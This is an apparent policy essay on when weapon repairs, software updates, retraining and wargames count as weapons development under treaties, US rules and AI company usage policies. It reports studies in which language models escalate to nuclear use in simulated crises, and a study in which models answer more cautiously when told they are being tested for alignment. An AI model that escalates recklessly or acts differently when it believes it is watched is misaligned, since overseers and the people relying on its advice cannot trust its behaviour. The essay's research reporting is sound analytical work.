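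Officials could reply that the old B61-7, with a yield of up to 360 kilotons, already threatened such targets. That argument is less convincing for Europe than for the United States. Kristensen notes in *Capabilities of B61-12 Nuclear Bomb Increase Further* that the B61-7 had never been in Europe, so the B61-12 would replace only weaker bombs there and add more capability. Whether the same bomb counts as an upgrade can therefore depend on which weapon it replaces.

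Kristensen also worried that a president might be more willing to use a precise bomb with less fallout. In *B61 LEP*, he wrote that the Air Force studied a precise, low-yield nuclear weapon in the early 1990s and that Congress rejected it partly for this reason. He argued that the B61-12 achieved many of the same aims without an openly new warhead. General Norton Schwartz, a former head of the Air Force, agreed about the bomb's capability. Asked whether it could hit new targets or would just do better against existing ones, he replied, "It would have both effects." But he thought it would strengthen deterrence and so make the use of nuclear weapons less likely.

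The two sides thus agreed on most of the facts. In claiming "no overall change", NNSA treated the lower yield as cancelling out the higher accuracy. This is reasonable if all that matters is which targets the bomb can destroy, but it leaves out fallout, the basis of Kristensen's worry about use. NNSA's claim also fits poorly with the government's own naming system. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons*, each numbered version of the B61 has components that changed its operational characteristics "in a significant way".

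The claim that the B61-12 replaced the B61-7 like for like has also weakened. In 2023 the government announced another version, the B61-13, to replace some B61-7s and give the president more options against "certain harder and large-area military targets". NNSA lists the B61-13 as a modification and the B61-12 as a life extension.

### Numerical limits in missile treaties

American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with long-range missiles, since they wanted to restrict new ones but let each side update its old ones. The SALT II treaty, signed in June 1979 but never in force, permitted "modernization and replacement" subject to its other terms (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). One of those terms barred each side from flight-testing or deploying new types of intercontinental missile, except for one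 light type.

The negotiators defined a "new type" of missile with percentage limits, which appear in the FAS copy of the treaty. The 1991 START I treaty had its own definition, in the US Department of State's *Definitions Annex*. Under either treaty, a missile counted as new if it crossed any one limit.

| Feature | SALT II | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any difference | Any difference |
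| Type of propellant in any stage | Any difference (liquid or solid) | Any difference |
| Launch weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, for the first stage |
| Throw-weight (roughly, the payload) | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, if the first stage's length also changes by 5% or more |
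| Compared with | Missiles flight-tested by 1 May 1979 | Every type declared previously |

The list omits range, accuracy and explosive yield, although they largely determine what a missile can do. This is probably because each country had to verify the other's compliance with SALT II by its own technical means, such as satellites, and a missile's size is easier to estimate from a distance than the quality of its guidance.

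Neither treaty would cover a missile with a range of 40 kilometres, but the same arithmetic can be applied to a missile of any size. Suppose the invented missile weighs 100 kilograms, is 2 metres long and has one solid-fuel stage. Under the SALT II limits, it could grow to 105 kilograms and 2.10 metres without becoming a new type.

Two teams each extend the missile's range to 60 kilometres. The first uses a more energetic solid propellant and adds folding wings so that the missile can glide. Its version weighs 104 kilograms and is 2.08 metres long, both 4% more than the original, so it is still the old type. The second team makes the same changes but also gives the motor a sturdier casing. Its version weighs 106 kilograms and is 2.12 metres long, both 6% more than the original, so it counts as a new type by either measure.

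Both versions give the army the same 20 extra kilometres of range. Under START I's looser limits, both would count as the old type. If the second team had fitted only the heavier casing and gained no range, the result would still have counted as new under SALT II.

### How small steps add up

A percentage limit also needs a fixed starting point. Suppose a rule allows any upgrade that adds no more than 10% to a missile's range, compared with the previous version. Five successive 10% upgrades would each comply, but together they would increase a missile's range from 40 kilometres to 64.4 kilometres, or by 61%.

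The SALT II negotiators avoided this by comparing every later missile with those flight-tested by a fixed date. If the first team's 104-kilogram missile gained another 4%, it would weigh about 108 kilograms and count as a new type, because the baseline would still be the original 100 kilograms.

As a weapon ages, a fixed starting point can also make repairs count as upgrades. Once the army has openly approved the 60-kilometre version, a mechanic who repairs one is restoring a range 50% above the original, though nobody would sensibly call that an upgrade. The starting point therefore has to move, but only after someone has reviewed the new version as a whole.

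Steps toward a new capability can also be spread across different machines. According to Kristensen, the older European aircraft could not use the B61-12's guidance because their computers could not communicate with the digital bomb. Allied air forces would get the full capability only with the F-35, a newer fighter. A reviewer who looked only at the aircraft purchase or only at the bomb delivery could miss part of the change.

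### Legal review under Article 36

International law uses no percentages. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. This duty applies during the weapon's "study, development, acquisition or adoption". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes Article 36 as one of the few rules of the law of war that also apply in peacetime.

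The article does not mention modified weapons. The usual interpretation comes from the Red Cross's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006). Under the guide, states should review an existing weapon if someone modifies it "in a way that alters its function". They should also review a weapon that has already passed a review "but that is subsequently modified", with no condition about function. An unmodified weapon can also need a review if a state is buying it for the first time or has joined a treaty that affects it.

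The 60-kilometre missile shows why the second part matters. A lawyer could argue that its function has not changed because it still destroys armoured vehicles, but if the 40-kilometre version passed a review, any modification requires a new one. The reviewers might ask whether the missile's camera can still distinguish a tank from a bus after a longer flight. They could approve the new version with conditions, such as a shorter maximum range near towns.

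The second part, read literally, would also require a review for a new coat of paint. A lawyer could complete that review in a few minutes, so a low threshold does little harm when crossing it leads only to a review. The same threshold does much more harm if crossing it means that an AI company refuses the work or closes the account.

An upgrade can also pass an Article 36 review and still be unwise. Greater accuracy may make a weapon easier to use lawfully because it endangers fewer civilians, but Kristensen feared that it would also make a nuclear bomb more tempting to use.

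### Effect, performance and design

An AI company that wants to allow repairs but forbid upgrades could use one of three tests. It could ask whether the weapon can now do something different to its targets (effect), whether measured figures such as range or accuracy have improved (performance), or whether its parts or dimensions have changed (design). The tests give different results for some ordinary changes to a missile.

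| Change | Effect test | Performance test | Design test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical battery | Not an upgrade | Not an upgrade | Not an upgrade |
| Different battery with the same output | Not an upgrade | Not an upgrade | Upgrade |
| Motor that fails less often | Upgrade: more missiles reach their targets | Depends on whether reliability counts | Upgrade |
| Smaller warhead with better aim | Not an upgrade, if it destroys the same targets | Upgrade | Upgrade |
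| Range of 60 kilometres | Upgrade | Upgrade | Upgrade, unless the test has a size limit such as SALT II's |
| Same missile, newly approved for use against boats | Upgrade | Not an upgrade | Not an upgrade |

The effect test best fits the purpose of a rule, because people care about what a weapon can destroy. But it is the hardest test to apply. The result depends on which older weapon a reviewer chooses for comparison, as with the B61-12 in Europe, and on whether gains in one respect can offset losses in another.

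A performance test gives clearer answers because engineers already measure range and accuracy. American export law uses a version of this test that ignores gains in reliability. However, any numerical limit gives engineers a reason to stop just below it. The test also doesn't cover abilities that nobody has listed. For example, the missile might gain the ability to choose its own target with no change in its range or accuracy.

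The design test is the easiest to check and the least informative. It counts the substitute battery as an upgrade, although the missile flies no better. If the test has a size limit, it can miss a 50% increase in range. American law on budget requests for nuclear weapons has a similar problem. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, it counts a weapon as new if its pit (the fissile core of the primary) or its canned subassembly (the secondary) was neither in the stockpile nor in production on 2 December 2002. Adding a guided tail kit to an old bomb therefore can't make it new, no matter how much more the bomb can then destroy.

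The same law's definition of a "modified" weapon, reproduced by GovInfo, is more useful. It covers changes to the pit or subassembly that are meant to meet a military requirement other than the original one. This would be a good general test if it weren't limited to those two components. An engineer who designs the 60-kilometre motor is working to a new requirement, while one who replaces an obsolete battery is trying to meet the old requirement of 40 kilometres, even if the missile happens to reach 41.

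The requirement test is also open to abuse, because officials can write requirements broadly. If the army had asked for a missile that reaches "at least 40 kilometres", the 60-kilometre version would meet that requirement too. A company using this test should compare the work with the documented performance of the last version that passed a full review, and allow small unintended gains.

### "Modify" and "development"

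Anthropic's public policy forbids users to "modify" weapons and sets no threshold. This is an advantage over the treaty limits, because a user can't reach 60 kilometres through a series of permitted steps. The reference to "retrofitted hardware" also helps cover kits that change an existing weapon. Such a kit can turn an unguided bomb into a guided one, though its designer may never touch the explosive. The B61-12 nuclear bomb's tail kit is similar to one for conventional bombs. Boeing had already delivered more than 225,000 of the conventional kits when Kristensen first described the nuclear version.

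The disadvantage is that "modify" literally includes fitting the substitute battery and even a better safety catch. A contractor with an ordinary account who has to replace an obsolete part can't rely on the argument that repair is exempt because the policy doesn't mention it, since the new part changes the weapon slightly. This is probably common with old weapons, so a short definition of "modify" would be useful. Anthropic could limit it to changes meant to improve a weapon's aim, range or destructive power beyond its approved specification. Even then, helping to design the substitute part could still count as weapons design.

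A rule against "development" alone has the opposite weakness, because a user could read the word narrowly and argue that a missile already in service is past that stage. Official labels make the argument easier. A contractor on the B61-12 could truthfully describe its work to an AI model as a life extension. Yet NNSA dates the programme from the start of "design and development activities", and its chart of the warhead lifecycle includes a "development engineering" phase for refurbished warheads. The engineers designed, tested and manufactured the tail kit much as they would have for a new weapon.

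OpenAI's policy avoids this gap if "development" is meant broadly. The company could remove the doubt by adding "or upgrade". A software-only change raises further difficulties because the weapon may look the same afterwards.

If the missile's manufacturer uses an ordinary account to ask for design changes that add 20 kilometres of range, Anthropic's policy prohibits the request and OpenAI's very probably does too, whether the redesigned missile weighs 104 kilograms or 106. A request is harder to judge when the motor's original propellant is no longer sold and the only substitute would increase the missile's range from 40 kilometres to 43. Anthropic's current wording prohibits designing that motor too. If Anthropic ever decided to permit such replacements, it could ask the manufacturer to load slightly less propellant to keep the range at 40 kilometres.

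## Are software updates to weapons in service development?

Unlike a new motor, new software doesn't have to go through a factory before it reaches the army. When missile units in the field report a fault, the manufacturer's programmers find the cause, change the code, test it and send out a file. Soldiers load the file onto launchers the army may have owned for ten years, and the programmers start on the next version. Any software company would call this work development, even though the weapon is in service throughout.

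In the narrow sense, development ends when serial production begins. This is hard to apply to software updates, because serial production of software is just copying a file. One could argue that every patch is development, because each release ends one round of development and starts another, or that no patch is, because development ended when the factory started building missiles in quantity.

### The software acquisition pathway

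The Pentagon's software acquisition pathway is a process for buying software that is designed for repeated releases. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the instruction that governs it requires government and contractor teams to use iterative methods such as DevSecOps, which combines writing, securing and running code in one continuous process.

The Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality*, a memo Hegseth signed on 6 March 2025, made this the "preferred pathway" for software in business systems and weapon programmes. Hegseth complained that the department still bought software through a process designed for hardware. He also made two flexible contracting methods the default for pathway programmes still in planning, and gave officials 30 days to produce an implementation plan.

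"Preferred" allows exceptions, and the order covers only software. A missile's body and motor could still go through Milestones A, B and C while its guidance code followed the software pathway. The missile could therefore be in full-rate production while its code was in development.

Since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon instruction has directed the department's organisations to use AI to deliver software faster (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Teams must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", review it as they would any other code, and record which models and versions they used. A human must approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to safety or security. These rules depend on what the code does, so they apply whether or not the weapon has entered service.

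### The F-35 upgrade

Development of a weapon can continue long after production begins, as it did with the F-35 fighter. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), production began in 2006, but the department completed the last phase of the original development programme only in March 2024. By then it had been working for years on Block 4, a set of improvements that includes new weapons, better radar and technology to avoid collisions. Many of these improvements need Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion package of software and more powerful computers.

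| | Original plan | Position in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of Block 4 | 66 capabilities | A smaller set, with the rest postponed or dropped |
| Completion of Block 4 | 2026 | 2031 at the earliest |
| Cost of Block 4 | $10.6 billion | $16.5 billion, estimated in 2021; no estimate yet for the smaller set |
| First combat-capable aircraft with TR-3 | 2023 | 2026 |

Software caused only part of the delay. The supplier delivered the main processor late and with defects, and an important sensor system was unfinished. Test pilots also found that the TR-3 software did not start up reliably. To avoid leaving more than 100 aircraft parked at the factory, the programme began in July 2024 to accept aircraft that could not fight, and used them for training. It had accepted 174 by May 2025, withholding about $5 million of the price of each.

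Those aircraft receive their combat software as an update after delivery. A rule that covered only work done before delivery would let an AI model write the code that turns a training aircraft into a weapon.

DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a review by the Pentagon's operational test office, describes similar trouble with software for the older computers. The programme planned three iterations of one version, 30R08, and needed at least 13. That version was first flown in December 2021 and was due for release in March 2023, but the programme still hadn't released it when the 2025 fiscal year ended in September 2025. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it that fiscal year, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. The programmers were adding new capabilities and repairing old ones in the same version.

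Late software also affects how many aircraft can fly missions, which is normally a maintenance concern. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials blamed part of the latest drop on software delays in new jets, along with corrosion and scarce parts.

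Small teams with simpler weapons can work much faster. Within hours of its failed flight, the rocket cell in Yemen asked Claude about it, so under a rule based on stages, the answer could change several times in one day.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) treats a change to a weapon according to how it affects the weapon's behaviour. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons select targets themselves, and most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming attacks.

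An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. A modification that makes a weapon autonomous also requires both reviews, unless one of the exceptions applies. A software update can therefore lead to a full review even if the hardware stays the same.

Smaller changes still require testing. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, testers must check, with automated tools where feasible, that later changes have not degraded "critical safety features". If an update adds an operating state, such as one in which a missile searches for a target, the test office can order separate tests of that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

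These reviews fit continuous software releases poorly. Under the directive, formal development begins at Milestone B for large programmes and at the end of a preliminary design review for others. A fielded weapon has already passed that point, so it is unclear when programmers who patch it every few weeks should seek the approval that comes "before formal development". The fielding review is easier to apply, because each release has a date. The deputy secretary can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need, and wartime updates are probably the most likely to qualify.

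A weapon can also become more autonomous without an update. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Altius, a drone made by the American firm Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but operators reportedly still decide whether it attacks. If the drone's software doesn't enforce that step, an army could remove it just by changing operators' orders. The directive addresses this by barring commanders from using a weapon more autonomously than its approval allows. An AI company's rule about writing software would not cover the change, because it requires no new software.

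The directive may soon change, because President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that orders the department to update it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Just Security gives the deadline as 90 days, which would have been 3 September. In July, Just Security described the update as pending, and the department doesn't appear to have published a new version since.

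Just Security calls for the new version to explain how tightly an operator must define a group of targets. Suppose an operator selects a formation of tanks and launches a swarm of drones, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The 2023 text leaves it unclear whether the drones would count as autonomous weapons if they then searched for the individual tanks. An update that improved their search could therefore be an ordinary improvement or could change the weapon's category, depending on how officials read the definition.

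### Retraining a fielded weapon

It is harder to tell what an update changes when the weapon uses a trained model to recognise its targets. If the hypothetical missile's camera worked this way, programmers could retrain the model on new photographs, changing its weights but none of the surrounding code. A reviewer can't tell from the weights what the missile will now attack.

Suppose the original model recognises 90 out of 100 tanks and mistakes 2 out of 100 buses for tanks. The army finds that it often misses muddy tanks, so the programmers retrain it on pictures of them. The new model recognises 96 out of 100 tanks, but it also mistakes 5 out of 100 buses for tanks, a change that nobody asked for or wrote code to produce. In a test that used only tanks, the update would look like a successful bug fix, although the missile is now two and a half times as likely to mistake a bus for a tank.

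Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, they must also show that this retraining is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. That speed is sensible for correcting the problem with buses, but it also lets the army add a new kind of target just as quickly. As with small hardware upgrades, officials should compare each retrained model with the last version that passed a full review.

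A language model could help by labelling the photographs "tank" or "bus". The labels determine what the missile attacks, so a set of labelled photographs is arguably a component for targeting under Anthropic's policy, even though labelling looks like clerical work. Separately from its weapons section, the policy forbids users to train an AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, so a manufacturer would need permission to train the missile's recognition model on Claude's labels.

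### Five kinds of update

The table sorts updates to the missile by what they change. It compares Anthropic's public policy with a hypothetical policy that bans only "weapons development", defined broadly as making a weapon more capable.

| Update | Example | Anthropic's policy | Ban on "development" only, broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | The launcher rejects commands from unknown computers | Prohibited if the code operates the weapon | Probably permitted |
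| Bug fix | The fire-control screen stops freezing | Prohibited as fire-control software | Probably permitted, though more missiles may get fired in time |
| Restored function | The missile can track vehicles at dusk again, after an earlier update broke this | Prohibited as guidance software | Probably permitted |
| New target type | The missile recognises boats | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| New autonomy | The missile chooses its own vehicle | Prohibited | Prohibited |

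If the hypothetical policy used "development" in the narrow sense, it would permit all five, because the missile is already in serial production. An army could change the missile from following a vehicle the crew chose to selecting one itself, and the policy would treat this as work on a finished product. This is a strong reason not to base a software rule on the narrow sense.

Anthropic's item on software "for the testing or operation of weapons" avoids this question because it applies at every stage of a weapon's lifecycle. Programmers normally count bug fixes as software development, along with new features, though a user could object that a fix isn't development. Even then, Anthropic's general ban on modifying weapons would probably cover the fix.

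This makes the clause easy to apply, but it treats a security patch like a new targeting mode. The broad ban on development separates the two but requires a harder judgement about each update. Whether an update counts as "restored function" is particularly uncertain because it depends on the starting point. To get TR-3 working on the F-35, the programme disabled some combat functions that aircraft with the older computers already had. Switching them on restores what the fleet could do, but gives the TR-3 aircraft an ability they have never had.

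### Should security patches be exempt?

A launcher that accepts commands from anyone is dangerous to the army that owns it and to everyone within range. Fixing that flaw doesn't make the missile faster or more accurate. Real weapons have security flaws too. DOT&E reports that testers found more cyber deficiencies in the F-35 in fiscal 2025, even though they ran only three of nine planned cyber tests. An AI company that refuses to help fix such flaws protects people from the weapon only if an enemy exploits them.

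Armies use "security" for a wide range of work, which makes an exemption for security patches difficult to define. The term covers stopping a stranger from taking control of a launcher, but also making a missile resistant to jamming, which helps it hit more of its targets. Directive 3000.09 reflects this overlap, since a change in the enemy's expected countermeasures can require a new review. A reasonable exemption would cover patches that prevent unauthorised people from controlling a weapon or reading its data, but not changes that help it reach a target despite the enemy's defences.

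Anthropic's policy has no such exemption, because its permission for authorised security research applies only to the section on computer systems. Anthropic could add a similar sentence to the weapons section.

### The missile's patch

Suppose a soldier finds that any laptop plugged into the missile's launcher can send the launcher a firing command. The manufacturer uses an ordinary Claude account to write a check that accepts commands only from approved computers. The code is part of fire control, so Anthropic's policy, as written, prohibits the request, although it poses very little risk. A policy that banned only development would probably permit it. If the flaw were in the program that counts spare batteries, both policies would permit the fix.

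Units then report that the missile loses moving vehicles when the sun is low. The manufacturer asks Claude to change how the guidance software predicts a vehicle's path while the camera can't see it. Anthropic's policy clearly prohibits this, even if the new code only restores the missile's specified accuracy. Under a broad ban on development, whether the change is prohibited depends on what it does. Restoring the specified accuracy is closer to repair, but letting the missile follow vehicles it never could before is an upgrade, even if the manufacturer calls it a repair.

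If the army's own programmers write the patches, their government's contract may permit both. American agencies also have a new reason to insist on such terms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the June memorandum requires them to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

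## Do training simulators and wargames count?

Unlike a software patch, a simulation does not change the missile launcher itself. Soldiers may practise on a copy of the launcher, or officers may play out a campaign in which the launcher is only a symbol on a map. Whether a simulation counts as weapons development depends partly on its type, because armed forces use the word "simulation" for at least four activities.

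| Activity | Example with the truck-launched missile | What changes as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator trainer | A crew practises loading, aiming and firing on a mock launcher | The crew's skill |
| Educational wargame | Cadets decide where to place launchers in an invented campaign | The players' judgement |
| Operational wargame or planning tool | Staff officers compare ways of using the launchers in a real plan | A plan or an order |
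| Engineering simulation | Programmers fly a simulated missile at a simulated vehicle and adjust the code | The missile |

Engineering simulations clearly count as weapons development because tuning guidance code in a simulator is part of designing and testing a weapon, as in Anthropic's drone trials. The other three are harder to classify.

One program can serve several of these activities. A diagram in U.S. Air Force slides on WarMatrix, the service's wargaming platform, shows students, analysts and "warfighters" as its users and includes force design, concept development, testing and real-time operations. A reviewer therefore can't classify a request from the software's name alone.

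### Player, adviser, umpire or scenario writer

A language model in an operator trainer might write the exercises, speak as the commander on the radio or explain to the crew why a shot missed. In an engineering simulation, it does an engineer's work, writing code and interpreting the results.

Models can fill more roles in wargames. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, see the most immediate use in writing scenarios. Organisers have to invent a crisis, draft intelligence reports and prepare answers to questions players may ask, and a model can do much of this quickly. It can also help players think through what the enemy might do, help umpires judge whether an unusual move is plausible, and look for patterns in hundreds of pages of notes after the game. People still make the decisions in all of these roles.

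Umpiring by hand is slow. According to Small Wars Journal, AI cut the time from hours to minutes in a series of Air Force exercises. An umpire also has a good deal of influence over what players learn. If the model scores eight of ten missiles as hits, the players may conclude that the missile is worth buying, even if the figure is wrong.

A model can also play in a wargame. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, describes a contest between US service members and an AI-controlled enemy, with simulated drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Afterwards, the human players can study their games with a review tool that includes a language model.

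### Thunderforge, GenWar and their successors

Thunderforge is the best-known American planning programme. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI, an AI company with a large defence business. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the system combines Scale AI's agents with a Microsoft language model and Lattice, a software platform from the arms manufacturer Anduril. Defense One (2025) reported that the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe planned to use it for "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment".

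Thunderforge includes wargames that support real military planning. According to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk, AI agents will simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". A course of action is a military plan that a commander can choose, which might set out where to move the launchers and when to fire. In May 2025 the Indo-Pacific Command was about to use Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy (Defense One (2025)).

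GenWar, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), has a wider range of uses. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) describes two main tools. GenWar TTX runs tabletop exercises for senior commanders and officials, with AI agents as advisers and enemy leaders. GenWar Sim lets players describe a move in ordinary language, then translates it into instructions for AFSIM, a physics-based simulation framework. AI players can also propose and test their own moves. APL expected to open a dedicated building for the work in 2026.

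Edward White, who leads GenWar TTX, said users could run "potentially hundreds of wargames in a matter of days" and look for patterns. According to NextGen Defense, APL is also adapting its tools to run on classified networks with sensitive data about adversaries, to model an enemy's vulnerabilities more precisely. More precise models would make the games more useful to students, but also to people planning an attack.

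The Pentagon has continued to invest in this area in 2026. Its January AI strategy calls for faster development of AI-aided military simulations and includes a project named Ender's Foundry (Washington Examiner, *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*). Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that a senior Air Force official said on 30 November that AI would transform wargames in the coming years.

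AI companies also take part in exercises themselves, such as the tabletop ones that the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements require. The Intercept reports that the agreements also include "threat ideation exercises" and forecasts of the risks that future models might pose. All of these activities seem to be mainly about AI technology, and nothing in the published wording suggests that the participants evaluate particular weapons.

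Exercises can lead to new equipment, however. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, an exercise with about 15 chief executives in September 2025 launched Project ARIA, a programme whose aims include delivering AI models to troops in the field. The exercise itself would not ordinarily be called software development.

### Models as national leaders

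Most published experiments put models in charge of a country and watch whether they escalate a crisis. An influential early one, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, used five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), each agent made military and diplomatic decisions for its country while another model described the consequences. All five models showed some initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study found similar results with 12 newer models.

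Escalation in automated wargames is older than language models. In a Stanford HAI policy brief, Rivera's team cites a 2021 study that found nuclear use more likely in wargames with heavy computer automation. Some of the tendency to escalate may therefore come from how people build these games.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set up a longer contest between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The roughly 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

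In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones for use against forces in the field. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the other's homeland. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. When a model made a nuclear move, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic attack | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
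|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. It was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game and usually won. If its six wins had been randomly distributed among its twelve games, all six would have been in deadline games only about 3% of the time, so the change probably wasn't luck. But the deadline games also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two influences.

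All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents. Under this rule, each nuclear move had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the player intended, and the opponent never learned that it was an accident.

Payne told Axios that his concern was decision support, where models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He doesn't think anyone is about to let a model launch missiles.

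### Later tests and the critics

In August, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test. The researchers came from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 questions, and asked eight models each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

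The results are closer to Payne's than they appear, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. Payne's models must have been considerably more willing than that to use nuclear weapons, since 95% of the games included nuclear use, but a low rate per answer can still add up to a substantial risk over a long crisis.

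The same model often gave different answers to the same question. On the escalation questions, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea, but 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear strategies.

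Consistency doesn't make the advice safe either. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Adding even one sentence to the prompt can change the result. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model rated 32 scenarios ten times with the ordinary prompt and ten times with an added sentence saying that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With the added sentence, the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. The probability of winning was the most important factor for 17 models with the ordinary prompt, but for only eight with the added sentence. A model that seems cautious in an evaluation may therefore give different advice to a headquarters.

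Critics disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie suspect the training data, because the classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at much greater length than backing down. To deter others, governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and models learn from those statements.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the rules of a wargame may be responsible for AI escalation. In their own wargame at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute. The models avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their models wrote their own moves instead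 of choosing from a list, so they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to find out.

Payne's rules make this explanation plausible. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A big enough lead won the game outright, and if neither side achieved one, the side that was ahead at the end won. A model that kept the peace for 40 turns could still lose, because the rules gave no credit for avoiding war. Real leaders may also lose ground when they back down, but they have other reasons to want peace, including their own survival.

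The other main complaint is about realism. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models, whereas a traditional wargame studies how people decide under pressure. League and Dawson accept this but think models' decisions are worth studying too, since human leaders may soon rely on advice from models. They also found that models sometimes repeat historical events. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter what had happened earlier in the game.

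Repeating a game many times doesn't solve these problems. A thousand runs can give a precise estimate of how often one model escalates under one set of rules, but if the rules or the training data bias it towards war, every run will have the same bias.

Given this research, a commander probably shouldn't yet trust a model's advice without checking it, because the advice depends so much on the country, the deadline and the wording. But the research doesn't show whether wargaming is weapons development. Launching warheads in a simulated war doesn't build a weapon, and a model that always recommended peace could still help an army decide which missile to build. A company worried about bad advice could restrict the use of models as advisers because they are unreliable, the reason Amodei gave for restricting autonomous weapons, without calling a wargame a weapon.

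### Why permit wargames?

The simplest reason not to count a wargame as weapons development is that it doesn't produce a weapon. When the game ends, the army has the same missiles as before, with the same range.

Players may also learn restraint from wargames. Panda and Reddie point out that states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so games are one of the few ways to study how leaders might behave in one. A player who sees a border clash end in the destruction of both countries may be more careful in a real crisis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI simulations could help by mapping many possible routes to escalation, even if they can't predict which one a real crisis would follow.

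This benefit isn't guaranteed. A game can also convince players that they would win a quick war, especially if the umpire favors their side. If models escalate more readily than people, students who train against them may come to expect an enemy that never backs down.

A ban would also affect people outside the armed forces, including the historians, peace researchers and hobbyists who play wargames. Payne needed Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 to act as national leaders in order to find out how they behave. If AI companies classified every simulated war as weapons work, they would hinder research into one of the more worrying things their models might do.

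### Why restrict them?

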